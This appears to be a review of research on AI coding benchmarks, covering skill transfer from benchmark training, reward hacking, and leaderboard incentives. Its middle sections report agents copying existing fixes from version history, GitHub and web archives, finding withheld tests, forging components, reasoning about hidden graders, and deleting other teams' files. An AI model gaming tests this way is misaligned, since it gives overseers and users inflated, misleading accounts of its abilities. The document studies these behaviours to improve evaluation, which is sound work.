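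*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026), a position paper for ICML 2026, examines whether training for SWE-bench makes a model better at coding in general. If it does, the model's scores should also rise on other tasks in Django, a website-building tool that accounts for 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The paper presents three tests built from Django's code, in which a model must write a function from its description, finish a half-written function, or find and repair a broken one.

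They tested seven public models that other developers had trained to fix software bugs, and the models those developers had started from. The training had raised SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the three Django tests and LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Two of the seven models sometimes ignored the required answer format, and these two had the largest drops. Without them, scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in 9, about what one would expect if the training had made no difference to these tasks.

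Shibaev and colleagues also trained models on each Django task separately. Every model improved on the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tests fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. For example, training a 32-billion-parameter model to finish half-written functions raised its score on that task by 14.5 points but lowered its repair score by 22.8.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a higher SWE-bench score means better coding in general, at least for models of this size. They are weaker evidence about RL, because most of the seven models had learned by imitating recorded solutions. Only DeepSWE-Preview's scores rose more often than they fell. It came from an RL project, but it also started from a newer model than the others.

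In the Django tests, each model also had to answer in one attempt, without tools, from part of the code. Models trained for SWE-bench had practised searching through a project, running code and correcting their own mistakes, but they could use none of these skills. All five of Surge's external tests, by contrast, involve tools. Perhaps training on long tasks mainly improves how a model organises its work and does little for its ability to write a particular function. That would explain why practice on office tasks helped on SWE-Bench Pro while practice on SWE-bench did not help on Django, but neither study tested this explanation.

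### When training on the test questions makes no difference

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined held-out questions in a different way. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's practice set and another, which they call the oracle, on the test questions themselves. Both copies then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the share of the oracle's score that the ordinary copy fails to reach:

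gap = (oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) / oracle's score

The gap is how far the score of the ordinary copy, trained on the practice set, falls below that of the oracle, trained on the test, as a share of the oracle's score. If the oracle scores 80% and the ordinary copy 60%, the gap is 25%. With reinforcement learning (RL), training on the test gave almost no advantage. The gap ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% across four benchmarks and two model sizes. On GSM8K, the larger model scored 91.9% after training on the test and 91.7% after training on the practice set. With supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce written answers, the gaps were between 4.7% and 36.0%.

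Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer show whether RL has taught a model to generalise. But perfect learning would also produce a near-zero gap, since a model that had mastered arithmetic from the practice set would gain nothing from training on the test questions. RL also makes it harder to memorise answers, because the model learns only whether its own answer was right. The large gaps under supervised training are a poor comparison, because in five of the eight cases even the copy trained on the test scored lower than the original model.

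The near-zero gap therefore shows that the models generalised well within a distribution, since what they learned from RL applied equally well to the practice and test questions. It does not show whether they learned the subject or patterns specific to the test. The results on HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, suggest the second. RL raised the larger model's score from 52.2% to 75.2%, and training on a tenth of the practice set was enough for about 21 of those 23 points. A model is unlikely to learn much medicine from so few questions, so most of the gain probably came from familiarity with the task, like the lead of newer models that disappeared after equal preparation. A benchmark can still rank models when the gap is near zero. On the MATH benchmark, the larger model beat the smaller one by more than 9 points.

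Chen and colleagues then made the tests differ from the training in three ways:

- **Difficulty.** They trained separate copies on five levels of mathematics problems. Copies trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but copies trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. The copies' average scores were nearly identical, so a single average would have hidden the difference.
- **Distance.** They trained a model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five groups that were progressively less similar. The larger model's gains were 7.25, 6.5, 5.0, 1.25 and −2.5 points.
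- **Changed rules.** They rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held, for example by changing the order of arithmetic operations. The larger model scored 41.2% on these problems, compared with 74.8% on a standard set.

The distance test bears most directly on transfer. The 2.5-point loss in the most distant group is too small to trust, since each group had only 80 problems and 2.5 points is two problems. The steady decline with distance is more convincing, and it also appeared in the smaller model. The changed-rules result is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues report no scores for the models before RL. The models may have relied on the familiar rules just as much before training.

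### What variety, scale and the base model change

The office model trained on 27 categories of task, while Xi and colleagues' models mostly trained in one environment at a time, which may explain some of the difference in transfer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of variety by separately increasing the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task. They fitted the results to the curve

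L = L∞ + K × D^(−α)

Here L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so lower is better. D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and L∞ is the value L approaches as D grows. K is a constant, and a larger α means that L approaches L∞ faster. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Halving the distance to L∞ would take about 5 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks, or 550 times as many attempts.

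He and colleagues found the same order in all 21 settings they tried. When there were few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. Adding a new software project, application or website helped most (α = 0.44), changing the tools or grader within an existing one helped less (0.28), and adding new problems with the same project and tools helped very little (0.07). This suggests that producing more tasks from the same template, the easiest way to expand a training set, adds little. However, they tested each model in the same field as its training. A model trained on some software projects did better on others, but that does not show that it would do better at accounting.

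In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, one on tasks in single environments and the other on tasks that spanned several, such as planning a trip with separate flight, hotel and restaurant services. This gave them the kind of comparison copy that the Surge studies lacked. The second copy scored 20.0% on an external test of assistant tasks, compared with 15.4% for the first. On τ²-Bench, the second copy scored 11.5% and the first 8.8%, but the second was no better than the original model, which had also scored 11.5%. In a separate check, their fully trained model gained 28 points on combinations of environments it had practised and 16 points on new combinations of familiar environments.

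Two other experiments favour variety. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming-contest problems with 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. The smaller but more varied synthetic set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set covered. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model trained on generated puzzles improved about as much on new families of similar puzzles as on held-out puzzles from the families it had practised. The gains were less than half as large on families that required a different kind of decision or restricted how the model could investigate. But the model also did far better at running a simulated shop for more than 1,100 turns, although its training tasks had averaged about 60 turns.

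Researchers can also vary the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that those who add tasks and environments often keep the same harness. A model can then adapt to that particular harness, however varied its tasks are.

More training on the same tasks does not substitute for variety. When Surge trained on its 363 office tasks a second and third time, performance stopped improving and then fell.

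The evidence is mixed on whether skills carry over better when the starting model is stronger. In Yu and colleagues' study, training did not improve a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the test of assistant tasks, while models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained about 7 and 9 points. But the 4-billion model gained more than the 8-billion one on new combinations of environments, and Xi and colleagues found almost no difference in transfer between models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. What a model already knows may matter more than its size. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text models first learn from, and very little in abstract logic, which is rarer. If prior knowledge does matter more, some apparent transfer comes from RL making better use of what the model already knew.

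### Over-practised students and varied environments

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that current training makes models too narrow. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he compared models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first. He used the comparison to explain why models that excel on tests still make basic mistakes when used for work. He attributed this partly to labs taking ideas for training environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on.

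Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, instead sees the same weakness as a reason to train on more varied tasks. It argued in 2025 that RL was at the stage language models had reached before GPT-3. Developers used to train a separate version of a language model for each task, until training on a huge variety of text produced models that could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expects RL on thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect.

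The experiments support part of each position. Sutskever's comparison fits the models that Xi and colleagues trained in a single environment, and the ones that gained up to 33 points on SWE-bench without getting better at other Django tasks. It fits the Surge results less well, because training on office work also improved performance at fixing software. Mechanize is right that variety helps, but the returns diminish. If He and colleagues' estimate held at larger scales, a lab that had already built 1,000 environments would need more than 5,000 to halve the remaining distance to the curve's limit, and that limit might be well short of perfect performance. The analogy with GPT-3 is also uncertain because web text was plentiful and cheap, while realistic environments are expensive to build.

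The disagreement is largely about what happens at larger scales than these experiments reach. The two Surge studies used 363 and 1,000 training tasks, far fewer than some leading labs may buy in a month. Those labs could test Mechanize's prediction directly by leaving an entire occupation out of training, along with its software and graders, and publishing how the model's score in that occupation changes as they add environments for other kinds of work.

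## Answers found in the test setup instead of worked out

The transfer experiments count a task as solved if the grader accepts the result. But an agent, a model that works through a task with tools, can sometimes produce an accepted result without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. This can inflate a score even if the developer kept every test question out of the training data, because the agent finds the answer while taking the test.

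### Two ways to pass without the skill

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule accepts something weaker than the designers wanted. For example, one task in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro asked for a new cache, a temporary store of data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the task's tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that stored nothing would pass. In the second kind, the scoring rule may be sound, but the environment lets the agent bypass the task. Benchmarks built from real software bugs are especially vulnerable to this because programmers have already fixed the bugs. The fix is usually on the public web and may also be in the project's version history, a record of changes that often comes with the code.

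*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) calls a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the intended skill. It counts an unearned pass as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade, or was meant to. In one case that wasn't a violation, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. The grader should have rejected the work, but the agent had not exploited anything. Both kinds of unearned pass make a model's score too high, though intent matters for judging the model's honesty.

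### Why training can strengthen the habit

RL reinforces whatever rewarded attempts have in common, including steps that exploit a leak. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports an early training run in which a model recovered solutions from reference code that the environment had left exposed. It did so in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. We can use these two figures to compare the chance of a reward with and without copying:

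(0.4284 / 0.1233) / (0.5716 / 0.8767) ≈ 5.3

Attempts that used the exposed code were about five times as likely to earn a reward as other attempts, so training strongly encourages copying. The researchers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files from tampering.

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered this problem through a suspiciously good result. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that their Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend of RL training, to about 64%. That would have topped the leaderboard, but the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. The agent had been finding the fixes in the version history. After the engineers removed that history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When the engineers blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and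 other sites, though not always successfully. Agents could carry this habit over to any benchmark with similar leaks, so a gain on an external test doesn't always show that useful skill has transferred.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The best-known measurement comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting, without seeing which had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved an existing fix instead of deriving one. Most of the copied fixes came from the public web.

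Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access, except to approved sites for installing software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages:

| Model | Standard setup | Sealed setup | Drop in points |
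|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (Max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (Max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Sealing the setup lowered every score in the table and changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 model settings that Cursor listed. The apparent progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 also shrank by more than half, from 14.8 points in the standard setup to 6.0 in the sealed one.

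The 63% figure is easy to misread because many models copy answers they could have worked out. On SWE-Bench Pro, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but sealing the setup lowered its score by only 14 points. If the whole loss came from tasks where it had retrieved the fix, the model could still solve about three-quarters of those tasks without it. Dan and colleagues similarly found that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed, and that it still passed 237 of them after they blocked GitHub.

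Cursor has a commercial interest in this result, because the same article recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives Cursor's own, CursorBench, as an example. But Cursor also reported that its own model had the study's largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and it no longer treats the standard score as reliable for that model. Dan and colleagues' result also supports Cursor's main finding, although most of them work at Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro and has an interest in promoting a repaired version.

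The sealed score may also be too low. An agent that copies the original fix passes even the benchmark's overly strict tests, so some of the 14-point drop may come from those tests rejecting good fixes that differ from the original.

### How much the problem varies

Models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks and compared models from the same developer on tasks they had all passed. The table shows the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which at least one passing attempt was a violation.

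| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The newest models in the last column may look for shortcuts less often, or they may have had fewer opportunities, because the test setups differed in whether agents could reach the internet or the version history. The comparisons are also small, at 36 to 104 tasks each.

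Reward hacking can hide progress as well as exaggerate it, because a newer model that does it less can look worse. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had used violations to pass 12 of those 13.

How often models cheat also seems to vary by developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates don't directly measure how much benchmark scores are inflated, because the tests also cover other misconduct, such as deleting another team's files to free up space.

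How often agents exploit a test also depends on its setup. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its graders judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. By contrast, *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark that grades work with its own clean copy of the code, found exploit attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials, eight of which earned any reward. Setting those scores to zero changed no model's rank and lowered no average by more than 0.13 points.

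### When evaluators corrected or disowned a score

How evaluators count attempts that used a shortcut can determine the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said that none of these was a robust measurement.

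Leaderboard operators have also changed published results. Terminal-Bench gave zero to trials in which the agent ForgeCode had downloaded the solution. It also removed two other companies' submissions because they had included solutions or test files with their agents. Terminal-Bench calls the second practice cheating because the submitter, not the model, was responsible. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable. Poolside patched them before running its tests, then checked the attempts and found no significant reward hacking.

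### Models that reason about the grader

A model can also aim its work at the grader without copying an answer. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the written reasoning of its o3 model during a stretch of RL meant to improve capability, before any safety training. As this training went on, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded, rewarded or monitored, both on hard engineering tasks and on tests of its conduct. The increase also appeared in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain it. In some cases the model searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

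This is not evidence that o3's scores were fraudulent. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments over the same period, as far as OpenAI could observe. Thinking about what a hidden test might check can improve the work, just as thinking about unusual inputs helps a programmer. But it can also lead a model to work only on what it expects the grader to check. The score then partly measures how well the model predicts the grading, and users who need something the grader doesn't check may get worse work than they would expect from the score.

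Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's conversations with its coding agent Codex. Those conversations involved other models, so the rate isn't directly comparable with o3's. If models reason this way much more often in tests than in ordinary use, a test shows their behaviour under unusual conditions, even if its environment is sealed.

### Remedies and what they cost

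The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks. With no such instruction, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. An explicit rule still helps because it makes clear what the task allows.

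Restricting access is more reliable, but it can remove things the task needs. Poolside found that parts of its own test software required GitHub, and that agents had good reasons to read the code of other projects there. Some tasks can't be done offline, such as one that starts with downloading a video. Blocking the internet can also make a task much harder. Luo and colleagues blocked it for a task in which three models had downloaded an existing description of a robot instead of reconstructing it. Each model then tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed.

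Checking that a withheld test is fully sealed off is also hard. In another task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to reach the withheld test, and repeating the agent's recorded steps no longer reached it. But a second copy remained elsewhere in the files, and one of seven new attempts found it. They therefore recommend running fresh attempts after each repair, which adds to the cost.

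Audits of agents' transcripts can catch shortcuts that sealing the test setup misses. Reading thousands of long transcripts by hand is impractical, so evaluators mostly use AI judges. Adams and colleagues note that these judges catch only the forms of reward hacking that someone has described to them. People also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. When two members of Luo's team classified 39 passes as legitimate, unearned or violations, they agreed on 31. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

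Better graders require skilled labour. OpenAI's human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers for 404 hours to revise the benchmark, repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89. They also blocked internet access and graded each solution in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents had forged software components they could not download. Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Models can evidently do this work without copying during the test, though they may remember some fixes from training. But the repaired benchmark is nearly saturated, and models' scores still differ widely only on a subset of 51 harder tasks.

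Every repair also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Under the rules for Terminal-Bench 4.0, evaluators must regrade old attempts after a change to the grader, and rerun the models after a change to the tasks or the agent's environment. If nobody pays for those reruns, a chart that mixes old and new scores may make the effect of the repair look like a change in capability.

### When looking up the answer is good work

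A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should usually use that fix, because it saves time and other people have probably tested it. Jain accepts that some tests should let agents use everything around a real project. Adams and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify, in which an agent working on a graphics task found a small published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly. Relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

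This is a good reason not to treat every lookup as misconduct, but it doesn't justify the usual interpretation of the score. Benchmark designers use old bugs because they come with known fixes and tests, but readers take the results as a guide to bugs that nobody has fixed yet, where the agent would have no fix to download. Opus 4.8's score of 87.1% is relevant to someone whose problems often have public solutions, while the 73.0% is a better guide for someone working on new or private code. Developers could publish both scores and state what the agent could access in each case.

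## What leaderboards reward developers for doing

A developer that publishes only the stricter of two scores will look worse than rivals that publish the higher one, even if its model is better. This can hurt the developer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that rankings influence which models people use, as well as a company's publicity, funding and revenue.

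It is less clear how many customers a high rank brings by itself. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compared scores on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the text, but good models would attract users without a leaderboard too. The eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) all distrusted leaderboards but still used them to narrow their options, and relied more on colleagues for the final choice. A high rank may therefore matter most for getting a model onto the shortlist.

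### A race that does not settle

A developer may consider targeted training a waste of money and still do it, because it can't see how much its rivals have prepared. In the earlier example, model A has a capability of 60 and model B has 55. Suppose preparing for the test adds 10 points to a model's score and costs its developer 2 units of profit. First place is worth 10 units and second place 4. The table shows what each developer earns.

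| | B does not prepare | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not prepare** | A earns 10, B earns 4 | A earns 4, B earns 8 |
| **A prepares** | A earns 8, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 2 |

If neither prepares, B can take first place by preparing. A then has to prepare to win it back. Once A does, B's preparation no longer helps, so B stops paying for it. A can then save money by stopping too, which returns both to where they started.

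A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium, but there is one if the developers choose at random, with A preparing two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The weaker model then comes first one time in nine. On average A earns 8 and B earns 4, so A is worse off than if neither could prepare, and B is no better off.

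Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse a general version of this game with any number of developers. The benchmark's designer moves first and decides how much training for the test to give every model before scoring it. On an ordinary benchmark that amount is zero. The developers then decide, all at once, how much preparation to add. A model's score depends on its capability and its total preparation, and each developer tries to maximise

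payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of the added preparation

Chen and colleagues consider only equilibria in which developers don't randomise. They prove that in any such equilibrium the models rank in order of capability and nobody adds any preparation. The developer of the last-placed model has no rank to lose, so it saves money by stopping. The model above it is then safe without preparation, so its developer stops too, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the ranking. But this outcome is stable only if, for every pair of neighbours,

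cost of overtaking the model one place above ≥ extra reward for moving up one place

If overtaking takes less effort than that anywhere in the ranking, there is no equilibrium. The danger in this model is therefore that developers keep trying to overtake each other indefinitely, not that the ranking settles in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. This conclusion depends on the rewards for ranking higher being large enough, and they did not measure what a rank is worth to a real developer. It is most plausible where scores are so close that a small gain changes the ranking, as happens on saturated benchmarks and on new ones so hard that every model scores near the bottom.

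### How equal preparation changes the incentive

The designer can make overtaking harder by using train-before-test, which gives every model the same practice, so a developer's own preparation adds less. Suppose the designer's training adds 10 points to both A and B, and any further preparation adds only 2. If A scores 70 without further preparation and B can reach at most 67 with it, neither developer has a reason to prepare further. With enough equal training, the general game also has a single equilibrium, in which no developer adds preparation and the models rank by capability.

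To estimate how strong the deterrent might be, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without equal training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, the same change would take an estimated 384,668 more. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends a fitted curve to more than 100 times the length of the training runs. At eight examples per step, the extra training would use about 3 million short questions, which a large lab might still consider worthwhile if first place were valuable enough.

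The result also rests on several assumptions about models and developers:

- **Practice affects all models in a similar way.** More capable models must score higher after equal preparation, and a weaker model must not find it easier to catch up at higher scores. The supporting experiments used models from one family, with size standing in for capability. Models from different companies may respond to practice less uniformly.
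- **Preparation costs every developer the same.** Some differences in cost fit into the model, but a large one can change the outcome. If preparation cost A 7 units instead of 2, A would earn only 3 by preparing and 4 by accepting second place. B would then stay in first place, and the ranking would settle in the wrong order.
- **Developers know how capable their rivals' models are.** In practice they often have to guess, especially about models that nobody has released yet.
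- **Scores contain no noise.** With noisy scores, a developer may gain a place by luck, or prepare more to protect a narrow lead.

Zhang and Hardt also helped develop train-before-test, so evidence from other groups would be particularly useful.

The outcome changes when the reward doesn't depend on rank. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of French and English language models, includes a game in which developers choose how much benchmark data to add to their training. Their gain depends on how far they exceed the average developer, and they risk getting caught. If the gain outweighs the direct drawbacks, the developers can all settle on adding the same nonzero amount. None of them then has an advantage, but all of them bear the drawbacks. The endless race therefore depends on rewards that jump when one model overtakes another, but wasteful preparation can occur without such jumps.

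### How many tests a developer must prepare for

Many leaderboards combine several tests, and how they combine them affects how much targeted training a model needs to reach first place. Suppose a model scores 60 on each of five tests, its rival scores 70 on each, and training on a test raises the model's score there to 100. Training on one test raises its average to 68, and training on two raises it to 76, which is enough to lead if the leaderboard ranks models by average score. If the leaderboard ranks them by the number of tests won, the model needs training on three.

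*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for real leaderboards. For each model, it finds the smallest number of tests on which the model would need a perfect score to come first. The table gives the median of this number across 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, and across 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU.

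| How the leaderboard combines tests | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) | MMLU (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Wins or ties at least half the tests against every rival | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Mean win rate is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each test, averaged over the tests. It is hard to manipulate because a perfect score on one test can't make up for middling ranks on the others. Suppose a typical model beats half the field on every test and the leader beats 95%. If the typical model came first on 21 of 24 tests, its mean win rate would be 93.8%, and it would need a 22nd first place to overtake the leader.

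These medians describe typical models, which are unlikely to come first. Manipulation matters more among the strongest models, where the choice of rule makes less difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five or fewer tests could move about 1% of models into first place under a simple average and about 0.5% under mean win rate.

Assuming that training produces a perfect score may also make the simple average look easier to manipulate than it is. If training adds only 15 points per test in the five-test example, the developer must train the model on four tests to lead on average, but still on only three to win most of them. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer, since real training may raise scores without making them perfect and may lower scores on other tests.

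A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are ranked, which is partly why the benchmark suite HELM switched to average scores in 2025. No method of combining scores helps much if a developer prepares for every test in the set, and this is easier for a lab that already buys thousands of varied training tasks.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Developers can also gain places by choosing which model to enter. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to a question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores, on a scale where

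chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before its Llama 4 release. To see how much such testing could raise a score, they entered two identical copies of a model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

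Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said that any developer could test several versions and that the benefit was small. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. It rejected the study's simulated gain of about 100 points because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. The study's simulation results are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both sides had a stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and Arena was defending its product.

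The two sides are partly describing different effects, one of which is luck. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with 95% margins of that size, the highest-scoring copy would appear about 20 points better than it really was. More votes make the margins smaller, which helps explain Arena's lower figure. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect of luck disappears if the public score uses only votes cast after the developer has chosen a version. In May 2025 the operator, then called LMArena, adopted a weaker safeguard. If a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, the score remains "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

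The other effect comes from real differences between versions, and new votes do not remove it. Arena considers this a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model. But the version that Arena's voters prefer may not be the best at other work. Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference and differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

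Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters.

A developer can also publicly enter copies of the same model and benefit if one scores higher by chance. In simulations based on Arena's published scores from January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that one extra copy could move some models up by seven places or more. They propose requiring developers to rank their own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer ranked above it, so the developer would gain nothing if the second copy got a lucky result.

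Luck can inflate the top score even when every developer enters one model and behaves honestly, because the model in first place was probably somewhat lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving this inflation takes about four times as many test questions. It advises developers to claim a record only when their lead exceeds the expected inflation.

### Whether leaderboards make models alike

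If every developer competes for the same rankings, their models might become interchangeable. Raman and colleagues looked for this in Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Models did become closer in overall performance: from July 2024, the gap between the leader and the tenth-placed model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. When a developer trailed its best rival by 10 more points in a category, its next release tended to improve by an extra 4.8 points in that category.

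They nevertheless kept some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues adjusted the scores for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, then compared what was left. Pairs of developers were no more alike than expected by chance, although some developers formed clusters. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics. Some strengths, such as Cohere's in creative writing, lasted throughout the period, but the differences between categories shrank in later quarters.

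This is fair evidence that developers are not all converging on one profile, at least within the kinds of conversation Arena covers. It can't rule out a broader similarity. If every developer had trained its models to please Arena's voters in all eight categories, the adjustment for overall level would have removed that shared change. The study also doesn't show that leaderboards narrowed the gaps, since developers learn from each other's methods too. Whatever the cause, the narrower gaps make overtaking easier, which in Chen and colleagues' game strengthens the incentive to prepare for the test.

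## Whether one general ability still explains scores across tests

Describing a score as capability plus preparation assumes that capability is a single number that applies to every test. If so, a model that does well on one test should do well on most others, which researchers can check. Statisticians call a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks a general factor. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

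### How closely tests agree

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. For n models without ties, it is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if they put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose two tests rank five models the same way, except that the model in third place on one test comes first on the other. That model moves two places and two others move one place each, so the squared differences in rank add up to 6 and the correlation is 0.7.

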